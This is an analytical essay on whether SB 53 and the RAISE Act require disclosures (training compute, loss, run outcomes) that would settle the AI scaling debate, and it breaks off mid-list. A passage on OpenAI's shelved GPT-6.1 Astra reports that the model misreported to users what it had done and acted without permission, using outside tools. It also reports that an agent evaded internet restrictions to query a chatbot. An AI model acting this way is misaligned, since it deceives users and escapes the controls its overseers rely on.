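# Do California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act produce usable data on AI scaling?

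## What a dispute about AI scaling needs to know

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are state laws on the safety of the most powerful AI models. They require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to release a report with each new model. Both laws apply to models whose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them, exceeds 10^26, so a developer has to count these operations to know whether a model is covered. Outsiders who argue about scaling, the practice of improving AI models by training bigger ones on more data, lack that count and might hope to find it in the filings.

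The argument has recently begun to matter in practice. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers base shared safety standards on a measure of how well their models predict text, and he published OpenAI's figures as a first contribution. Anthropic replied with its own curve within two weeks.

### Training runs, compute and loss

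A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A training run sets these values. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model a huge body of text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the right token a little more probable. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this later stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

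The unit of cost is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. A rule of thumb for pretraining goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the model, to find out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much again. That gives six operations per parameter per token, so for N parameters and D tokens the training compute C is

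C ≈ 6ND

DeepMind trained Chinchilla in 2022 with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token puts its pretraining at about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the threshold in the two state laws is about 170 times higher. The rule does not extend to reinforcement learning, where the model also generates its own attempts and the compute depends on their number and length.

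Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to the fourth. The negative natural logarithm of that probability is 0.69 if the probability is one half and 2.30 if it is one tenth. The loss is the average of these values over every token in a text, and researchers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Lower is better, and the text must be held out, meaning that it wasn't used in training.

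Two models' losses are comparable only on the same held-out text. Even then, one model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may produce longer tokens than the other's, and longer tokens are harder to predict. One remedy is to divide the total loss by the text's length in bytes instead of its number of tokens. The coding company Magic does this in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026).

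### The scaling laws and their repairs

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from model size, amount of data and compute. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the standard picture, in which loss falls along a power law, which looks like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Kaplan and colleagues established this in 2020 with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. In their fit, loss is proportional to C^-0.050, where C is compute, when the developer divides compute well between model and data. Ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11 percent, and cutting it by another 11 percent takes ten times as much compute again. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law, so a sceptic who only observes that each step takes more compute than the last is restating it. The interesting claim is that loss, or usefulness, now improves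 by less than the law predicts.

Kaplan and colleagues also gave advice on spending. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.4 times larger and the data only 1.9 times larger. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained over 400 models and fitted their losses to the formula

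L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because text is never fully predictable. The next term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for too little data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, a 2026 essay, compares model size to a telescope's aperture and data to its exposure time, where a longer exposure can partly make up for a small aperture. The model size that minimises L for a given C = 6ND grows as C^(b/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, that is the square root of C, so model size and data should grow in step, each about 3.2 times larger for ten times the compute. Chinchilla, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, demonstrated this.

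The constants in the formula later turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best split in three ways, one of which was to fit the formula. In *Chinchilla scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) rebuilt part of the original data and refitted the formula. Their estimates matched the data better and agreed with the other two methods. The rule of equal growth still held, but anyone who had used the published constants to judge whether a new model was above or below the curve had compared it with the wrong curve.

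Later work has mostly narrowed what one can safely conclude from such a curve. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* finds that much of the disagreement between the two papers arose because the earlier team left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and worked with small models. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that leaving out E, as some earlier studies did, badly understates the exponents. With E included, the line on a logarithmic chart should bend, so a bend by itself is not evidence that scaling has hit a limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that E is 1.7 and a model's loss is 2.0, so the removable loss is 0.3. If a bigger run removes a third of that, the total falls to 1.9, and one commentator can report a 5 percent reduction in total loss while another reports a 33 percent reduction in removable loss.

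*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula fits Hoffmann's own runs well but predicts larger runs from smaller ones less accurately as the gap in compute widens. The formula also assumes that the model sees each token once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out, while *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) places modern pretraining somewhere between a shortage of compute and a shortage of data. Prediction can still work. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts. But OpenAI was fitting its own runs, with its own data, and knew all the inputs.

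### The dispute, and where the trends stand

One side holds that each tenfold increase in compute now improves models less than it used to. *Has AI scaling hit a limit?*, by the investment firm Foundation Capital, collects the press reports on which this view rested in late 2024. According to those reports, OpenAI's next model, Orion, had improved on its predecessor far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, Google's next Gemini was falling short of internal hopes, and Anthropic's next Claude was late. Stanford's AI100 report of November 2026 still describes scaling as hitting limits, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*. The other side answers that pretraining has kept improving models (Raschka calls it merely "boring"), or that the gains now come from reinforcement learning and from compute used at answering time, when a model reasons at length before it replies.

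Twelve days after news of the Stanford report, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the figures. From 2022 to early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

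Capability scores show a different timing. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this speedup came from OpenAI, and that the rate of improvement of Anthropic's models doubled similarly in late 2025. METR separately measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. *METR time horizons* reports that this length was growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a slowdown once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute.

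Models have clearly not stopped improving, and pretraining is improving faster than at any earlier time in OpenAI's series. But these charts are weak evidence about returns on compute, because they all plot progress against date, which is a poor proxy for the size of a training run.

### Six items that would move the argument

An outsider could test a claim about scaling with six kinds of information, each of which rules out explanations that the others do not. These are the compute used in each run, the size of the model and its training data, loss on held-out text, comparable capability scores, the outcomes of all runs including the bad ones, and some way to verify the figures.

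The dispute needs compute per run first, because it is about how much models improve with more compute. Raschka's one complaint about OpenAI's chart was that he would love to see training FLOP on the horizontal axis. The steep fall in loss in 2026 would be a triumph if it took three times the compute, but a disappointment if it took a hundred times. Without the compute figures, the fall has at least two possible explanations. One is that pretraining has become much more productive. The other, which the forum user gw (2026) calls the null hypothesis to beat in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of research and a backlog of compute in quick succession.

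Magic's post gives an example of the missing chart. On private code, its runs at roughly 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP reached losses of 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte. The first two tenfold increases in compute each cut loss by 9 or 10 percent, and the last cut it by 4 percent. These are a company's figures about its own product, and the runs are small compared with those the state laws cover. Still, readers can see that the last increase reduced loss by less and ask why, which they can't do with OpenAI's chart.

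Without such figures, outsiders have to estimate how fast better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, and their estimates vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of around three- or fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a rate of several times a year, possibly ten or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 16 to 60 times, based on models that reach a given level with the least compute so far, and relies on outside estimates for its compute figures. Bigger training runs could account for much of recent progress if the rate is threefold a year, but would hardly matter if it is sixtyfold.

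Model and data size are a separate item because the same compute can produce quite different models. Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP would also train a model of 7 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. By the formula, that model should end with a higher loss than a balanced one, but it is far cheaper to run, so a developer might accept the higher loss. An outsider who knows only the compute and sees a mediocre loss may mistake the effect of a business decision for a limit of scaling. The developer may also have run short of fresh text and repeated old text, which breaks the formula's assumption that the text is new. Data quality matters too. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient and better models 3.7 times.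 Its training runs were at 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the legal threshold, so the ratio may not carry over to the largest runs, but the results still show that a token count alone can mislead.

Held-out loss separates the contribution of pretraining from that of later training. GPT-5.2 (late 2025) was clearly far more capable than GPT-4 (early 2023). Believers in pretraining could credit this to bigger and better pretraining, but sceptics could argue that pretraining had stalled and reinforcement learning had made up for it. OpenAI's figures favour the sceptics for those years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reads them as showing little difference in pretraining between the two models, with gains resuming at GPT-5.3. He also gives reasons for caution: OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for that, the held-out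 sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Publishing a loss without the test text and tokenizer would not settle that disagreement.

Pretraining loss cannot replace capability scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that when pretraining loss is held constant, the capability of openly released models still rises over time at about half the rate of the best open models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent of that rate.

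But the scores have to be comparable. If a new model gets 95 percent on a test where the last one got 92, readers can disagree about whether progress has slowed or the scores are too close to the maximum to show it. If the new model also reasoned for ten times as long before answering, the three-point gain may not come from training at all. Few benchmarks cover enough generations of models to show a trend, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* acknowledges.

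The outcomes of all training runs matter because companies release the models that worked. Orion, the model in the 2024 press reports, came out in early 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was enormous and expensive, and few people wanted it. *GPT 4.5* called it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". A disappointing model may reflect a real limit, but it could also reflect a run that was smaller than people assumed, poor data, or a problem during training. In OpenAI's new figures, GPT-4.5 predicts code about as well as the much later GPT-5.5, which is some evidence that the extra size helped. Comparing the loss OpenAI forecast before the run with the loss it got would come closest to settling the question. A list of abandoned and restarted runs would also help, since a curve drawn only through the successful runs makes scaling look smoother than it was.

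Finally, the dispute needs figures that outsiders can verify, because the parties who hold them have a stake in them. METR was allowed to publish almost none of the underlying data when it assessed the pace of Anthropic's progress in 2026. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart without trend lines, then with public models only, then with only the largest model family of each period, and found that a one-off jump followed by a moderately steeper slope also fitted the points quite well. OpenAI's loss figures come from a sample of its own code, so an outsider cannot rerun the test. Without access to the records, outsiders cannot refute a sceptic who dismisses a company's favourable figure as marketing, or a believer who attributes an unfavourable one to the company hiding its strength from competitors.

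## California's SB 53: what developers must publish

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Nearly everything it makes companies publish is in section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). That section requires a frontier AI framework, which describes how a company manages catastrophic risk in general, and a transparency report, which comes out with each new model. It doesn't require either document to include compute, loss or the outcome of a training run.

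### The framework and the transparency report

Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework. It must describe how the company approaches ten matters. Five concern the risk itself: the capability thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, the safeguards it applies in response, how it reviews both of these before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, how it involves outside assessors, and how it handles the risks of internal use. The other five concern the organisation: which standards it follows, how it protects unreleased model weights, how it responds to safety incidents, how it makes sure staff follow the procedures, and when it updates the framework. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

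A developer could define one of its thresholds by training compute. The framework would then include that threshold, but still not the amount of compute used in any actual run.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The table compares the report's eleven fields with the six items.

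| Field | Who owes it | Bearing on the six items |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | Every frontier developer | None |
| A way for people to contact the developer | Every frontier developer | None |
| Release date | Every frontier developer | Run outcomes: one run led to a release |
| Languages supported | Every frontier developer | None |
| Types of output, such as text or images | Every frontier developer | None |
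| Intended uses | Every frontier developer | None |
| General restrictions on use | Every frontier developer | None |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Large developers only | Capability scores, if the developer gives them |
| Summary of the results | Large developers only | Capability scores, if the developer gives them |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Large developers only | Verification, but of risk tests only |
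| Summary of other steps taken under the framework | Large developers only | None, unless the framework itself uses compute |

A smaller developer's report could therefore be complete at half a page. Of its seven facts, only the release date is useful in the scaling dispute, and only for plotting progress against time. The act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company would not face one even if it left out these facts.

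The summaries from large developers are more promising, because tests for catastrophic risk often measure capability too. If a company measures how well each of its models finds and exploits software flaws, and publishes every score, outsiders get a data series. But the act does not require scores. A company can report that two successive models both stayed below its threshold for dangerous cyber capability without revealing whether the second was slightly better or twice as good. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the near-final bill, notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. Each developer chooses its own tests, how long the model may reason before it answers, and how much of the result to summarise.

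Nothing in the table corresponds to compute per run, model size, held-out loss or training data. However, a separate California law, AB 2013, already requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data.

### System cards, voluntary extras, redactions and false statements

A developer may put the required information inside a larger document, and the act names system cards and model cards as examples. This spares companies from writing the same thing twice, and readers may get more than the law demands, since a system card can contain extra results. But the required facts have no fixed place or format, and a reader can't easily tell which parts of a system card the act requires and which the developer could drop next time. The committee noted that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth" between developers. Outsiders studying scaling need the same few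 numbers for every model, and long documents with varying contents are a poor substitute.

The act encourages, but does not require, developers to disclose more than the list, in line with industry best practice or better. Training compute would be one such disclosure, and a company that doesn't publish it still complies fully. Voluntary figures can still be valuable, as OpenAI's loss figures were, but the company decides which models to include, which test to use and when to publish, and it can stop publishing when the results become unflattering.

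SB 53 lets a developer redact whatever it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must then describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These records will probably not give a later investigator useful data about training, because they contain only what the developer would otherwise have had to publish. The act does not require a developer to publish how much compute it used, justify leaving the figure out, or keep a record of it.

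Redaction would matter more if the state added a compute field, because developers could plausibly claim that the size of a training run is a trade secret. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet have already argued, in a joint letter that the committee reprinted, that the law should exempt trade secrets from disclosure instead of making companies justify their redactions.

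Finally, the act bans some false statements, which could in principle make published figures more trustworthy. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. The act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

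Suppose a large developer writes in a system card that it trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, when the true figure is 8 × 10^26, to make its methods look four times as efficient as they are. This would badly mislead anyone who studies scaling, but on a plain reading the ban on false statements does not cover it, because the figure has nothing to do with catastrophic risk or the developer's framework. The ban would apply if the framework promised new risk tests whenever training compute had quadrupled and the developer gave the lower figure to explain why it skipped them. That would be a false statement about compliance, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The ban would also apply if the developer cited low compute as evidence that a model was harmless. A court might read the ban somewhat more broadly, since the act calls for a liberal construction, but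 only to serve the act's purposes, which concern risk. Other laws still apply, so a false figure might get the developer into trouble with investors or customers.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Releasing a model to a few selected customers counts as deployment, but using it internally or lending it to an outside group mainly for evaluation or development does not. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report when that training run starts, fails, restarts or finishes. Large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models in internal use, but those summaries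 are confidential.

A developer can change a released model considerably without publishing a new report. SB 53 requires one for "substantially modified" versions, but the developer's own framework explains how it decides which changes are substantial. A company could train a released model for months with more reinforcement learning, conclude by its own criteria that the change was not substantial, and publish no new report, even though the additional compute might be what a sceptic wanted to know about.

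OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example of a model that never triggered the duty. OpenAI planned to launch it in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed further details from the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布GPT-6.1 Astra新模型* (2026). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it sometimes continued without their permission, even using outside tools when this might be a security risk. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,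 said that it was not reliable enough to release.

This observation is valuable for the dispute about scaling because it concerns a recent run at a leading company, with a known outcome (the model stayed internal), a rough statement of what had improved and a reason for shelving it. The public learned all of this from the press and the company's own statements. SB 53 required no transparency report, because OpenAI never deployed the model. The faults Jain described also don't clearly amount to a critical safety incident, which a developer must report to the state. Jain described a model that misled its users, but the act counts deception as an incident only if a model uses it against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

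OpenAI did release the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and its safety overview for that model compared the model's resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) with that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, it would have needed to publish a report on that model too, and the public would have learned more about its risks. But the act would not have required OpenAI to disclose the compute used to develop the model, so outsiders could not have told whether its gains were large or small for the money spent.

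OpenAI has disclosed interrupted training runs in the same informal way. In a post about the path to Astra, it wrote that it had paused certain frontier training for two weeks after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, had held back larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and had restarted one large run on 28 August. According to 凤凰网, it announced another pause in September, affecting its most capable models, after an agent got around the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Such dates help readers interpret progress charts, because a pause for security reasons can look like a slowdown in returns. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish them, to state the size of the restarted run, or to disclose whether that run was related to GPT-6.1 Astra, and other developers can pause and restart runs without telling the public.

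An archive of transparency reports is therefore a biased sample of training runs, and the bias can make added compute look more or less effective than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes five runs with equal compute, and the models beat the previous one by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 points on some capability index. The average gain is 5 points. If the company releases only the models that gained at least 5, the public sees an average gain of 7 and overestimates the effect of the compute. If it withholds only the most capable model, for safety reasons, the public sees an average gain of 4 and underestimates the effect.

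Commercial judgement usually pushes in the first direction. GPT-6.1 Astra seems to be an example of the second, because it was more capable than the models OpenAI had released. Outsiders could try to correct for this if they knew why each model had stayed internal. But they don't even have a count of the runs, so no standard correction is available, and neither believers in scaling nor sceptics can safely assume that the missing models would support their view.

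### How the text came about

Neither of the two versions of SB 53 that the committee analysed, in July and September 2025, required developers to publish compute, loss or the outcomes of training runs. Lobbying weakened the bill but did not remove such a requirement.

Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, also wrote an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have needed safety protocols before training began and an independent auditor to check their compliance. The public would have received redacted records, and the Attorney General could have demanded the originals. Fines for serious harm would have run up to 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model, or 30 percent for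 repeat offences, so enforcement would have required establishing that cost. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model. The bill would thus have given officials more information about compute, but the committee's summary mentions no duty to publish it.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected to a solution not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Such an analysis would need much the same figures as those needed to settle the scaling dispute.

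The experts he then convened proposed more openness in five areas, but did not recommend collecting those figures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists the areas as data acquisition, safety practices, security practices, testing before deployment, and the effects of models once in use. The experts chose areas where companies were especially secretive and the public case for openness was strong. They relied on an index that scored 14 major developers on transparency in 2024, when the average score was 32 percent for the sources of data and 15 percent for effects in use.

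Their report uses training compute to decide which companies a law should cover. It notes that a developer can estimate compute before training, for its own budget, which suggests that companies could easily produce the number. The report gives model size and the amount of data a similar role, citing the EU's AI Act, under which the regulator may consider both when it designates a model as risky. The recommendation on testing comes closest to one of the six items. It covers assessments of capabilities as well as risks, but SB 53 requires only the risk assessments.

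Bommasani and colleagues also answered the objection about trade secrets. They argued that developers lose little by publishing what competitors already know, and that more sensitive information can go to the government if it keeps the information secure. They were discussing disclosure in general, but the argument fits compute quite well if rivals do know roughly how large each other's training runs are.

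By July 2025, Wiener had turned SB 53 into a transparency bill based on this report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its earlier *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described a major goal of the bill as more transparency about "the training and capabilities of foundation models". The draft had no specific disclosure requirement for training, but some of its other requirements were stronger than the final act's and would have helped outsiders. A developer would have had to state how far others could reproduce its risk assessments, how much access outside evaluators had received and for how long, and what limits it had placed on what they could publish. It would also have had to post on its website its risk assessments of models used internally. The committee's amendments added requirements to state whether a model had reached any of the developer's danger thresholds and,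 from 2030, to undergo annual independent audits.

The Legislature removed most of this in early September, in amendments that, according to the committee, answered opponents' concerns. The amendments dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and reduced the disclosure requirements. They added the list of seven basic facts as a lighter requirement for developers below a new revenue threshold of $500 million. They also made assessments of internal use confidential. That was perhaps the largest loss for the scaling dispute, because those assessments could have given the public some record of models that companies used but never released. Under the July text, the public might have learned something about GPT-6.1 Astra from a filing if OpenAI had used it internally.

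Anthropic supported the final version of SB 53, writing in its letter that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier developers already did by publishing safety frameworks and system cards. This helps explain the bill's contents. A law based on existing practice will rarely make companies publish numbers they have chosen to withhold.

It would be unfair to call the act a failure for this reason. According to its opening findings, legislators wanted to warn policymakers and the public of serious risks from the most advanced models, such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, without burdening smaller companies. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon serves that aim directly, while the number of operations used to train the model is only loosely related to it. The findings mention public access to information about frontier capabilities,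 but not returns on compute.

Critics can fault the act by the standard in one of its own findings, which calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" on the ground that voluntary reports had been inconsistent. The seven basic facts are standardised, but they are the least informative part of the report. The evidence about risk is in the summaries, where each developer chooses its own tests. Readers therefore have much the same difficulty comparing how dangerous two companies' models are as they do comparing how well the companies used their compute.

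## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. That version covered models based on the cost of computing, and it required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She signed the rewritten act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is mostly California's law with a registration requirement added.

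### The version passed in June 2025

The bill that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and its "compute cost" exceeded $100 million. The compute cost was the cost of the computing used in the model's final training run, priced at average published US cloud computing rates at the start of training. The developer estimated this cost itself, and the estimate only had to be reasonable.

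This measure was fairly well designed for studying scaling. Developers pay very different prices for computing because some rent machines, some own their data centres, and some may get discounts from cloud companies that have invested in them. Using market prices removes those differences. Outsiders could also roughly convert the cost back into operations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, so a model with a compute cost of $280 million used about 2 × 10^26 operations. Misjudging the chips' speed by a factor of two would put the compute estimate off by the same factor, which is tolerable when comparing runs that differ tenfold but not when they differ threefold.

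The definition also counted only the final training run. If a developer spent $80 million on an attempt it abandoned and then $150 million on a successful one, the model's compute cost was $150 million. The bill also left unclear whether reinforcement learning was part of the "final training run", although much of the recent dispute is about how much progress comes from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

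The bill used compute cost only to decide which models and companies it covered. It did not require developers to publish their cost estimates, send them to the state or keep the calculations, so the public would not have seen the figures. Outsiders could have inferred from a company's compliance that it had spent more than $100 million on computing, but this is already well known for the leading developers.

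The bill also covered a model made from a covered model by knowledge distillation if the new model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The bill as the New York State Senate first printed it had no $5 million minimum. At the invented prices above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly 1/28 of the general threshold.

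Distilled models complicate the study of scaling because much of their capability comes from the compute used to train a larger model. On a chart of capability against training compute, a distilled model appears to need very little compute for its capability. A reader who doesn't know it was distilled may attribute this to better algorithms. Estimates of progress based on the model that reaches a given level with the least compute, such as MIRI's, are particularly prone to this mistake. The June version would have applied safety duties to some distilled models, but it would not have required developers to label them as distilled.

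It also covered fewer companies than the $5 million figure suggests. The duties applied only to a "large developer", one that had trained a covered model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. A company that trained its own large model met the spending threshold with that model alone, since it cost more than $100 million. A company that only distilled other companies' models, at $6 million each, would have needed to distill 17 of them to meet it.

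Before deploying a covered model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Those officials could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. The protocol had to describe the developer's testing procedure in detail, including how it checked whether running the model with more computing power would make it more dangerous. Such tests could help separate what a model gains in training from what it gains by reasoning for longer, but the protocol described only the testing procedure, not the results.

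The bill required the developer to record the specific tests and their results, "as and when reasonably possible", in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep these records while the model was deployed and for five years afterwards. Of everything in the bill, this requirement came closest to providing one of the six items, comparable capability scores. With a full description of a 2026 test, a researcher could give the same test to a 2028 model under the same conditions and measure the difference. However, the bill gave researchers no right to see the records and did not require developers to send them to the state. The attorney general would presumably have obtained them only in an investigation or a lawsuit.

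Two less noticed provisions would also have produced better records than California's law does. One is the definition of "deploy", which included a developer's own use of a model for anything other than training, development or evaluation. A company that used an unreleased model in its ordinary business would have needed test records for it. If OpenAI had used GPT-6.1 Astra in that way, it would have needed a record of the model's abilities even though the model never reached customers.

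The other is the ban on false statements, which applied to knowingly false or materially misleading statements and omissions in the required documents, whatever their subject. A developer that deliberately understated its training compute in a protocol would probably have broken the law if the figure was material. California's ban, by contrast, covers only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework.

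### What the rewrite changed

When Hochul signed the bill, she objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no provision on compute cost or distillation and no duty to keep replicable test records.

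| | Passed in June 2025 | In force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost; distilled models over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations, later training included |
| Companies with the full duties | Over $100 million in compute costs for covered models | A frontier developer with revenue over $500 million |
| Public documents | Safety protocol | Framework, plus a transparency report for each deployed model |
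| Risk test results | Developer keeps replicable records | Developer publishes summaries |
| Training compute or its cost | No duty to publish or file | No duty to publish or file |
| Independent audit | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The June version required no public report on each model, so outsiders might have seen a description of the tests without any results. Under the rewrite, large developers must summarise the results for every frontier model they deploy from 2027, as in California. But the rewrite no longer requires the detail a later investigator would need to repeat a test.

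The switch from compute spending to revenue also changes which companies have to provide those summaries. A new company with almost no revenue that spends $300 million on a single training run would have had the full duties under the June version. Under the final text, it would have to provide only the seven basic facts that California also requires. That is unfortunate for the scaling dispute, because such a company would be an interesting test of what compute alone can achieve.

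On the other hand, a limit in dollars would have exempted more models over time. If chips became twice as fast at the same rental price, the 10^26-operation run in the earlier example would cost about $70 million, and the June version would no longer cover it, while the final text still would. The final text also clarifies how to count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, by adding their compute to that of the original run. But on a plain reading, it now covers a distilled model only if that model's own training exceeds 10^26 operations, so most small models that get their abilities from large ones fall outside the law.

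Published accounts disagree about whether New York requires an audit. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* tells companies that they must "implement, document, and audit safety and security protocols", but neither the June version of the RAISE Act nor the final text requires an audit in the sense of an inspection by an independent party. The closest requirement in the June version was that developers review their own protocols annually. The final text requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk and to report how far outside evaluators were involved for each model, but the developer could report that it used none. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, also treat the audit as an Illinois addition to what California and New York require.

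New York's framework duty differs slightly from California's, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches the ten matters, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles them. The difference could matter because the attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish a compliant document. A developer that promised in its framework to test for dangerous hacking ability, without naming a test or a threshold, might meet California's requirement but not New York's.

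For the six items, the extra words matter mainly where a framework already refers to training compute. If a company promises to repeat its tests whenever compute has grown fourfold, "in detail" could well require it to explain how it counts compute and which model it measures the growth from. Outsiders would then learn how the company counts compute, but not how much any run used.

### The disclosure statement and the registration portal

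New York's clearest addition to the Californian model is a form. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the act. The statement must give:

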